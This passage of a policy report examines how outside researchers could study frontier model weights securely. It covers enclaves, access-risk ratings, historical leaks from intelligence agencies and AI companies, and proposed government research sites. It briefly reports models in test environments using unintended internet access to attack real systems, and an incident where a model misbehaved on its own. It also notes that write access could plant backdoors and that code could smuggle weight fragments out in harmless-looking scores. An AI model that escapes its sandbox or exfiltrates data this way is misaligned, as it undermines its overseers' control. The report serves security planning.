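The 2024 trial involved no secrets. GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a job and run it in a shared enclave, but it did not test whether the enclave would protect something people wanted to steal.

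GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal information about a model, and leave that problem for later research. Their researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which most developers would want to hide.

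A second trial, in 2026, used a closed model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside testers ran secret prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI. They could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not reach this milestone, because neither side put in anything confidential.

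This is good evidence that a major developer will accept the method for ordinary testing. It is weaker evidence about research on a model's internals, since the testers only needed to send prompts and read answers. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller and older models, so its theft would have harmed the company much less than the theft of its best model.

White-box work should be possible in the same kind of enclave, because the approved program can in principle record activations or fine-tune a temporary copy. But neither trial is known to have included white-box work, and the developer would have to check such a program much more carefully.

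### What a dishonest party could still do

Attestation shows which software is running. It does not show that everyone involved is honest, and each party keeps some ways to cheat.

| Party | What it could do | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supply a different model, or delay approval | A fingerprint of the weights fixed in advance, and deadlines in the contract |
| Researcher | Hide pieces of the weights in the results | Code review and a strict limit on output |
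| Owner of the machines | Infer secrets from timing, or tamper with the chips | An independent host and chips that resist tampering |
| Chip maker or attestation service | Vouch for an enclave that is not secure | Several verification services, though everyone still has to trust the chip maker |

The fingerprint would be a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the whole file that changes if any parameter changes. The developer could publish the hash before the researcher chooses a test, and the enclave could recompute it and include it with the results. The researcher would then know that the developer had not swapped the file after seeing the test. To know that customers use the same file, the researcher would also need attestation from the servers that run the public service.

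A dishonest researcher has a harder task, because the developer reads the program first. But a program can still hide data in results that look harmless, for example in the last digits of a long list of scores.

Whoever owns the building has the best opportunity for a physical attack. Trask and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trust the host, since the hardware protects the files from it. But earlier secure processors had flaws that let attackers read protected data, and the SL5 draft found no commercial chip designed to resist physical attack. A developer that sent its best model to an enclave in someone else's data centre would rely on the guards there as well as the encryption.

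### RUSI's access-risk matrix

The RUSI taskforce tried to work out which kinds of access create which dangers. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025, and compared eight kinds of access with eight risks. They gave a High rating where the access is a main route for the attack and the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps significantly, and Low that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are the ratings for querying a model and for reading or changing its internals:

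| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding the model from knowledge of its design | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
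| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | Not rated | High |

Reading internals is rated High for theft because someone who can read the weights can copy them exactly. It is also rated High for accidental exposure because a misconfigured storage folder could make the weights public. But the category covers both weights and activations, so a researcher who needs activations from one layer gets the same rating as one who can open the whole weights file. A developer that used the ratings without separating weights from activations might refuse access that carries much less risk.

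Hurel and colleagues judge write access the riskiest kind of access overall, and it has the most High ratings. A person who can change the weights could remove the model's safety training or plant a backdoor. Unlike a jailbreak, which affects one session, a change to the weights affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.

That reasoning applies best to a model that people will go on using. In a research enclave, the developer can give researchers a temporary copy to fine-tune, then delete it when the researchers finish. A backdoor in that copy would never reach a customer, so the main danger in this kind of research would be theft of the altered copy rather than tampering.

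### The controls and their gaps

To counter theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend protected hardware for access to weights, environments that block exports, watermarks in the output, screening of personnel, and contracts that require researchers to destroy data afterwards. To limit the risk from stolen logins, they recommend issuing physical security keys and giving each person as little access as possible. They also recommend login details that expire automatically, so that access doesn't last too long. Most of these are ordinary security practices, so they are cheap to adopt.

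Their list of controls has no entry for tampering, even though that risk helps make write access the most dangerous kind. The closest measure is fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which they list under jailbreaks. A site that lets researchers change weights would need further rules, such as a ban on moving an altered copy into a product.

The project also focused on people who misuse access or make mistakes, and mostly left aside models that misbehave on their own, as one did in UK AISI's July incident. A tester could have followed the advice on logins and contracts and still connected Mythos 5 to the open internet.

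Hurel and colleagues considered access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not by government regulators or police, and they did not cover open-weight models. Their ratings therefore do not directly apply to a state laboratory, which may have better guards but is also a more attractive target for foreign spies. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops. Developers have an interest in treating deep access as dangerous, though their involvement does not make the ratings wrong. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and nobody has yet checked them against a record of real incidents.

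### The developer's control over the research

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the developer controls the research and can watch it. A developer that learns of an embarrassing finding early can prepare a reply or retrain the model before anyone publishes. The RUSI controls would add to this power, because Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control and recommend session logs and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

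Some of this is hard to avoid. A developer needs to know quickly if its public model can help someone build a weapon, and logs are one of the few ways to catch someone stealing the weights. The objection is strongest where the research concerns the developer's own conduct, such as whether it planted a hidden loyalty in the model or ignored a known fault.

One response is to seal the research so that the developer cannot read it, as the Gemini trial did for prompts and answers. Sealing code is harder. In the 2024 trial, both sides had to read the program before they approved it. A developer would be reckless to run secret code beside its weights without other protection. A small fixed limit on output would make the risk of theft tolerable, though secret code could still extract short facts about the model's design. Alternatively, a reviewer both sides trust could read the code and confirm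 only that it does not copy the weights.

Another response is to have an independent host run the enclave. The developer would then find it harder to watch or interrupt the work, and the researcher would not have to rely on the developer's machines. But the host could also make mistakes. Irregular, a private company that tests unreleased models for leading developers, admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of its test environments accidentally had internet access and that models used it to attack real systems. An independent host for weights would need to be at least as secure as the developer it replaced, and it would give attackers another target.

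Contracts can deal with problems that hardware cannot. An agreement could specify which versions of a model researchers may study, how long they have, how quickly the developer must answer requests and who settles disputes. It could let the developer remove security-sensitive details from a publication but not unwelcome conclusions. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice already promise outside evaluators access to internal components and to versions without safeguards. But the code qualifies this promise with the word "appropriate", which it doesn't define, so developers have plenty of room to refuse.

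A law would be stronger than a contract. RUSI says the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. It adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Developers may share more with UK AISI because it cannot punish them, but that also makes it easier for them to stop sharing.

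A British contract or law would not have fully solved the problem of September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked for models to be withheld. With a copy of the weights in Britain, UK AISI could have kept studying the models it already had, but it would still have had to wait for the new ones.

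## Leaks from government agencies and from AI companies

If government researchers had their own copy of the weights, they wouldn't depend on the developer's schedule, but the developer would have to trust the government to keep the copy safe. Very large collections of secret files have leaked from US agencies with cleared staff and guarded buildings, two of them mostly software. Files have also leaked from AI companies, over a shorter period and with less public scrutiny.

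### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began releasing details of the CIA's hacking tools. Programmers at the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence had built the tools on a development network separate from its main office systems. One of those programmers, Joshua Schulte, had copied them almost a year earlier.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes the theft. Schulte had fallen out with another developer, and in March 2016 managers moved him to a different branch. In April he used his powers as a server administrator to regain control of a project he had lost. The CIA noticed, warned him and took administrator powers away from the developers. But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session beforehand, and it kept working. On 20 April, after his colleagues had left the office, he used the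 session to restore his powers and copy the tool archives from the backups. He then returned the network to its previous state and deleted hundreds of log files.

The agency identified the right person and took a sensible precaution but still lost the files. A site that holds weights would have to end a person's open sessions when it withdraws their access, and guard its backups as strictly as the working copy.

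The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls day-to-day security at the centre "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords and could use removable drives without effective controls. The centre had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The task force blamed a culture that often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, as any research laboratory may be tempted to do.

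The network did not monitor users' activity, so the task force could only estimate that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. That range runs from less than a fifth of a one-terabyte model to 34 copies of it. The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The task force admitted that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet.

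The CIA had certified and accredited the network, which met every requirement in force at the time. Accreditation alone therefore did not guarantee security.

The review also contains rare evidence, from a real theft, that large files are harder to steal. The Gold folder, which held the finished versions of the tools, took up several terabytes. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because its size made it harder to export. But the folder was also better protected, and the task force based its conclusion partly on what WikiLeaks had chosen to publish. Prosecutors later described the stolen files as the centre's entire tool development archives, so the conclusion may have been wrong.

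According to the Department of Justice, the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff and operations at risk. In February 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, a term that also covers child pornography offences, contempt of court and lying to the FBI. *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, by the US press freedom group RCFP, calls it the longest sentence yet for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying. In the United States, someone who stole a company's weights would normally be charged under trade-secret law instead, where the maximum is 10 years per count, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government.

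### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA and offered to auction more. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools, and US prosecutors have not charged anyone with the leak.

There are several theories about how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools. An NSA hacker may have left them on an outside computer during an operation, where the target or another state found them. An insider may have passed them on, or they may have come from a home computer. Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA developer, took secret files home between 2010 and 2015, and Russian hackers reportedly copied files from his machine. A judge sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison for keeping the files, but the government has not publicly linked him to the Shadow Brokers.

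The theory about an outside computer would apply less to a research site, because the NSA has to take its tools out of secure networks to use them against other people's computers. Weights in a laboratory can stay in one building until someone deletes them. The theory about Pho applies fully, because a tired or ambitious researcher might also want to keep working at home.

On 14 April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Four weeks after the release, other attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for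 WannaCry.

The harm therefore came from people who had probably played no part in the original theft. Stolen weights could spread in the same way if the thief published them. They would be harder to deal with in one respect, because a software update can make a hacking tool useless but cannot disable a stolen model. Defenders would have to fix whatever the model could attack.

Theft of hacking tools and weights is also hard to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The CIA and the NSA had no missing files to alert them that their tools had been copied.

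### Insiders and outside hackers

Five other cases help to separate failures of people from failures of networks.

| Case | What happened | Classified network reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | An NSA contractor copied an estimated 1.5 million documents and gave some to journalists | Yes, from inside |
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Hackers took background-check records on 21.5 million people; US officials suspected China | No |
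| Harold Martin, arrested in 2016 | An NSA contractor took home an estimated 50 terabytes over about 20 years | Yes, from inside |
| Jack Teixeira, arrested in 2023 | An Air National Guard computer technician posted secret documents in an online chat group | Yes, from inside |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025 | Hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter some systems | Not as far as the public knows |

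In all three cases that reached classified networks, the person responsible had a clearance and a reason to be there, as did Schulte. The outside hackers took their data from unclassified systems, which suggests that isolation works against people who attack over the internet. But in 2008 a foreign intelligence agency's malware got into the US military's classified networks through an infected USB drive.

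Martin's case weakens the argument that a model's size protects it. Limiting outgoing network traffic does not stop someone from carrying drives out of the building, and Martin took home the equivalent of 50 one-terabyte models without anyone stopping him. Prosecutors never showed that he passed anything to anyone else, and he received a nine-year sentence for keeping the material.

As in Schulte's case, there were warnings about Teixeira. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence he did not need for his job and had told him to stop, but he kept his access. An Air Force investigation found that some of his superiors had deliberately failed to report what they knew. Teixeira was later sentenced to 15 years in prison. A small research site might handle such warnings better because its managers would know everyone, or worse because they might hesitate to report a colleague whose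 skills they could not replace.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden, on how the agency tightened its controls. Two authorised people must now approve decisions about sensitive data, the agency monitors staff for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors check for breaches of the rules. But Martin escaped notice until 2016, and the CIA's task force complained in 2017 that the CIA had been too slow to act on earlier breaches elsewhere. A developer should therefore ask when a laboratory's controls took effect and which machines they cover.

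The theft from the Office of Personnel Management exposed personal information about the people who keep defence secrets, though not the secrets themselves. Applicants for clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use, and a foreign intelligence service could use those answers to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. The vetting that makes a government laboratory attractive to developers therefore also created records worth stealing. A company that vetted its staff with the similar form in the SL5 draft standard would have to protect the same kind of records.

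The 2025 intrusion is more relevant because the NNSA oversees Los Alamos. It happened in July, about two months after OpenAI delivered its o3 weights and, if Vox's dates are right, before the Venado supercomputer joined a classified network. The Energy Department said the hackers affected only a very small number of systems. Nobody has reported that they reached Venado, but the episode shows why a developer should not hand over weights until the promised isolation is in place.

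### AI tools against classified systems

All these cases date from a time when people did the hacking. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports on a test that American agencies carried out with Anthropic. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

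The Next Web (2026) cautions that this was a demonstration of speed, not a breach the government suffered. The public also doesn't know where the testers started. A model placed inside a classified network has already passed the barrier that has stopped most outside hackers, so the result is more informative about what could happen after an insider or an infected drive brings in an attacker's software. It is still a reason not to assume that a system is safe because it is classified, and the agencies that ran the test can at least fix the flaws it found.

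### When companies lost weights

The best-known leak of model weights was that of LLaMA, one of the strongest models of its size when Meta released it in February 2023 to academics and others who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the files on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could copy them. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and to inadequate protection. Meta had let recipients download the full model and had no technical means of controlling it afterwards.

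In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked when an employee of one of its early customers posted a compressed version online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was genuine.

In both cases the weights leaked after the developer had given them to someone else. These leaks are the most direct evidence in the public record against sharing copies, but they are evidence about careless sharing. Meta approved many people whom it could not supervise, and they kept the files on whatever machines they had. A laboratory with one copy, a few dozen vetted staff and guards at the door would be a very different recipient.

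Hackers have also taken weights directly from a developer. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models soon appeared online. NovelAI was not a frontier developer, and its security was probably much weaker than Google's or OpenAI's. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. None of the government cases involved a frontier model's weights either, but agencies did not have any until recently.

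A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on answers collected from OpenAI's models. A copy in a closed laboratory adds almost nothing to this risk, because the rival can query the public service.

### When companies lost other secrets

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took information about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four charges in March 2024 and alleged that Ding took the information while secretly working for two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague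 scanned Ding's badge at the office to hide that he was in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

Ding took documents, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any weights. His method would have worked badly for a terabyte of weights. But he went undetected for more than a year at a company with far more security experience than most AI developers.

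An October 2026 case at OpenAI also concerns what people know rather than the model file. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a company team that searches for listening devices found a recorder on 30 September in a conference room that executives used. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October. OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

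The discovery counts in OpenAI's favour, since few companies search their rooms for microphones. OpenAI placed the suspected engineer on leave and restricted access to parts of the office while the FBI investigated. But according to the FBI, the engineer was still able to return to the same room on 5 October and look behind the television. The guarded doors and escorts in the SL5 draft are meant to prevent this kind of access.

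In the same month, the security company Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents entered through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

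The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have something to gain, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic depends on a reputation for it. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

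If Anthropic's account is right, the barrier between its office systems and its weights held. But a spy could use salaries and private messages, like the stolen clearance forms, to decide which custodian to approach.

Outsiders had already gained access in April to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a security specialist who said that the outsiders had needed only a contractor, the pattern of a web address and a guess. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if an online forum could get in, China must have done so already, but offered no evidence. The outsiders could use the model, but nobody has reported that they obtained its weights. Anthropic could therefore end their access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

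### Why counting leaks misleads

By a simple count, government agencies have lost more secret material than AI companies, and they have lost it from the kind of isolated network that a research site would use. Several factors make this comparison unfair to the agencies, while a few others make it too favorable to them.

The public learns about only some losses. Prosecutors used part of the CIA's review as evidence in Schulte's trial, and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it from the Department of Justice, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Without a trial, the review might still be secret. Companies can also keep breaches secret. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff but not the FBI, and outsiders found out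 only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

The law does not yet ensure that the public learns when weights are stolen from an AI company. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a theft of weights to the state if it results in death or injury. It would not require a report if a spy copied a model and used it quietly. The EU's code of practice is stricter. Companies that sign it promise to tell the AI Office about serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within days, but the AI Office does not have to tell the public.

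Thieves' motives also affect what becomes known. Schulte, Snowden, Teixeira and the Shadow Brokers all made public what they had, which is why their cases are well known. A state that stole a frontier model would want to use it without alerting the developer. The absence of known thefts from the leading AI companies is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

Government agencies and AI companies differ enormously in size. Roughly 1.3 million people are eligible for Top Secret information in the United States. Five of them, Snowden, Martin, Pho, Schulte and Teixeira, were caught between 2013 and 2025, or about one case a year for every 3.4 million people. That rate would imply one theft every 68,000 years at a laboratory with 50 staff, which is not a credible estimate because most people with clearances cannot copy an agency's most valuable files, many thefts never come to light,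 and foreign spies would be far more interested in 50 people who work beside frontier models than in 50 ordinary officials. The calculation does show that a few famous leaks among more than a million people are weak evidence of how one small team would behave.

Intelligence agencies have faced determined foreign spies for decades, while AI weights have been worth stealing for only a few years. Fortune (2024) reported a phishing attempt against OpenAI's staff, which the company disclosed alongside its action against accounts linked to China and Iran. As models become more useful to states, companies will face more of the attackers that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, so their record so far may make them look safer than they are. A government laboratory that received those models would attract the same attackers, in addition to those it already faces.

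The leak records of government agencies and AI companies differ too much to show which is safer overall, but they are more useful for showing where each is weak. Agencies with isolated networks have mainly lost files to people they had cleared, while the clearest cases of developers losing weights came after they gave them to outsiders. A government copy is exposed to both risks, because the developer gives the weights to an outside agency, where cleared insiders look after them.

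### The arithmetic of a second copy

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing a model's weights in a year, and that a government site holding a second copy has a 3 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both copies stay safe is 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.15 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 7.85 per cent. The second copy raises the total risk by more than half, even though the government site is safer than the developer.

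In general, if the developer's risk is *p* and the site's is *q*, the second copy adds *q* × (1 − *p*). The last term is there because a theft from the site makes no difference to the total in a year when a thief has already taken the developer's copy. A second copy consequently adds less when the first is badly protected:

| Developer's yearly risk | Total with a second copy at 3% | Added by the second copy |
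|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.97% | 2.97 points |
| 5% | 7.85% | 2.85 points |
| 20% | 22.4% | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 51.5% | 1.5 points |

A developer with weak security therefore has less reason to refuse a government copy on the grounds of theft than one with excellent security, which has the most to lose by sharing. Protecting the first copy still matters, because the total is much higher in the lower rows.

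Whether or not the two thefts are independent, the total lies between 5 and 8 per cent, as long as the two starting figures are right. It would be 5 per cent if every thief who could rob the government site could also rob the developer, for example through a flaw in chips that both use, and 8 per cent if the two thefts never happened in the same year. The starting figures are a bigger weakness than the assumption of independence, because nobody has the data to estimate them well.

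Shortening the stay and giving fewer people access can both lower the site's risk. If outside attackers account for 1 percentage point of its 3 per cent annual risk, insiders account for 2 points, and 40 people have access, then each person contributes 0.05 points, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of a leak each year. That is far higher than the rate among all cleared staff because these 40 people can reach the file. This example also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the year. The developer's own copy stays in place all year, with a risk of 5 per cent.

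| Arrangement | Added source of risk | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Government copy for a year, 40 people | 3% | 7.85% |
| Government copy for a year, 10 people | 1.5% | 6.43% |
| Government copy for 30 days, 40 people | 0.25% | 5.24% |
| Government copy for 30 days, 10 people | 0.12% | 5.12% |
| No second copy, 10 visitors at the developer's site for a year | 0.5% | 5.48% |
| No second copy, 10 visitors at the developer's site for 30 days | 0.04% | 5.04% |

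On these assumptions, shortening the stay to a month helps much more than cutting the staff by three-quarters. However, the table overstates the benefit of short stays. Delivering, installing and deleting a model are risky however briefly the site keeps it, and a copy forgotten on a backup stays at risk for years. Short stays also limit research the most.

A two-person rule like the SL5 draft's could reduce the risk of theft more than cutting staff would, with less harm to the research. If ten people each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of deciding to steal the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.5 per cent. If stealing them takes two people and each decides independently, the chance falls to about 0.001 per cent. Real colleagues are not so independent, since one may recruit or deceive another. The rule also fails if people share passwords, as they did at the CIA,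 or if one person can use an old session after everyone else has gone home.

The last two rows show the advantage of an enclave run by the developer. Visitors add some risk, but they don't give outside attackers a second building to break into. A government copy with ten users is riskier than ten visitors to the developer by less than a tenth of a percentage point for a 30-day stay, but by almost a full point for a permanent team. Accepting a government copy for a permanent team would therefore have to be justified by research that the team could not do as a guest.

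## Proposals for a government research site

Several American organisations have proposed government sites that could hold frontier weights, but only one proposal makes research on the models' internals a main purpose. That proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would turn CAISI into a much larger body called CAISI+. Its 80 to 150 technical staff would do interpretability and alignment research as well as testing.

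The memo argues that some evaluations need full access to the weights, so CAISI+ would have to host the models. That does not quite follow, since a developer can offer white-box access on its own servers. The case for government hosting is better for tests that use classified data, as the NNSA's did.

CAISI+ would keep the weights in a small, air-gapped SL5 facility and run less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's version of the memo adds access to existing SCIFs for top-secret work. CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The author accepts that CAISI+ could not host weights without a secure enough cluster, because the risk of theft would be unacceptable.

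The plan was for CAISI+ to be fully operational by early 2027. As of late 2026, CAISI's budget had not grown, and nobody appears to have started work on the secure site.

### Pilots that only run models

Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, proposed a larger programme in 2025. The White House would coordinate its three stages over two to three years. CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert an existing building. One of the two departments would then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories.

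The pilot sites would test security equipment, train staff and run models for government clients. They could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it needed much stronger protection. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test the security of important AI systems every three months by attacking them with real spies' methods. Nevo does not list safety research among the sites' purposes, but a pilot site would need many of the same protections as a research laboratory.

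RAND has since designed such a pilot. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 site with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now thinks proven technology is enough to build this kind of site.

The change is possible partly because the site would do little. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides about securing an AI data centre against a foreign state, lists similar compromises: fixed software, no networking, few people on site, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. Those choices suit an agency that wants answers to prompts, but they would restrict exploratory research even more than the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding. A site with research tools would probably cost more than a pilot that only answers prompts, because somebody would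 have to check each tool as carefully as the rest of the software.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, returned to the idea in 2026. It wants the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres to build a prototype at SL4 or SL5, perhaps with chips donated by AI companies. Developers could move their most sensitive weights there "if the situation demands it", and agencies could test new models with less risk that one would escape. The institute wants a separate cluster for experiments in verifying what AI developers do, because some verification equipment gives attackers and insiders more ways to breach security. Research tools could create the same risk.

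| Proposal | What people could do with the weights | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | Test models and study their internals | $155–275 million to set up, $67–155 million a year to run |
| RAND's design, proof of concept | Run models with fixed software | $37–50 million |
| RAND's design, enterprise scale | The same, for more users | $277–345 million |
| Nevo's full-scale sites | Use frontier models at SL5 | Tens of billions of dollars |

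These costs are not directly comparable because the sites would serve different purposes, but they suggest that a government could afford a research site without paying for anything like Nevo's final stage.

### More than an ordinary SCIF

A national project to develop the most advanced AI would need more protection than most SCIFs offer, according to AI Frontiers. It would need its own servers with no outside connection, and investigators would have to search the supply chain for back doors. These measures are reasonable for a site that holds several companies' best models, even if it never trains one.

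The same article discusses the difficulty of recruiting scientists to work there. The policy analyst Dean Ball predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo replied that most staff at an AI company never need to read the full model's weights, so only small groups would have to accept the strictest conditions. That answer works less well for a site meant for studying weights, although its researchers could do any work on open-weight models in an ordinary office.

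### Research centres that already exist

The government could also start with organisations it already trusts, such as federally funded research and development centres. Universities, non-profits and other outside bodies run these centres under long-term agreements with government agencies. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that such centres assess frontier models for the NSA's classified process. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

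Federally funded centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of working for defence agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The federation wants them to check the government's judgments and does not ask them to keep weights, although one of them, Los Alamos, already holds a developer's model.

Using an existing centre would save the time it takes to find land, hire guards and set up a vetting office. The centre would still need protections specific to weights, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data. It might also need to recruit most of its AI safety researchers, because its cybersecurity staff may not have experience with a model's activations.

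### Clearances and foreign researchers

Government vetting for high-risk jobs, including those that need a Top Secret clearance, has become faster but still takes months. The whole process averaged 148 days in early 2026, down from 220 in the summer of 2025, against a target of 75, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

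Contractors wait longer for clearances. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that a first Top Secret clearance in industry now takes an average of 243 days across all cases, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision afterwards. Staff at a centre run by MITRE or a university would probably face a wait closer to this figure. Access to the most closely held intelligence can take more than a year, and even the government's faster hiring routes often add three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025).

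New staff could build and test tools on open-weight models while they waited for permission to enter the secure rooms. The council's *Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people going through vetting start work after a preliminary check, though only about half of agencies supplied data.

Nationality is a harder problem because only US citizens can normally obtain a clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* studied researchers worldwide who had papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 57 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 13 per cent in the United States.

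Neither figure measures citizenship. Some researchers born abroad have become US citizens, and some Americans studied abroad, so the share who could not get a clearance is probably well below 70 per cent. Requiring clearances would still probably exclude many of the people a site would most want.

A site might not need clearances for all its work, since a company's weights are not normally classified. Just Security proposes that AI companies vet foreign staff according to what they can access, as defence and chip companies do under export-control rules. Most would need only basic checks. People who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, continuous monitoring and a review of their finances and foreign ties. Some would also need an export licence. US policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for military technical data, so Chinese staff might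 have to stay out of certain weapons tests.

A laboratory could run nuclear and other secret tests on one isolated system, open only to cleared Americans, and general interpretability research on another, open to anyone who passed deeper checks. Both the developer and Congress would have to accept foreign researchers on the second system. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee has held a hearing on the security risks of foreign nationals from "countries of risk" working at the national laboratories.

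Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle. Frontier companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, and many AI experts hold company shares or options that they might have to sell before they could work for the government on that company's models. The Institute for Law & AI warns that few people will sell for a short assignment, and that restrictions on later jobs could also deter them. The institute wants a reserve of experts whom the government vets in advance and calls up in a crisis. A research site could use a similar reserve for visiting scientists, so that each visit did not begin with months of paperwork.

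### How many chips a site would need

The number of chips depends mainly on memory. A model with one trillion one-byte parameters needs 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, or four newer chips with 288 gigabytes each.

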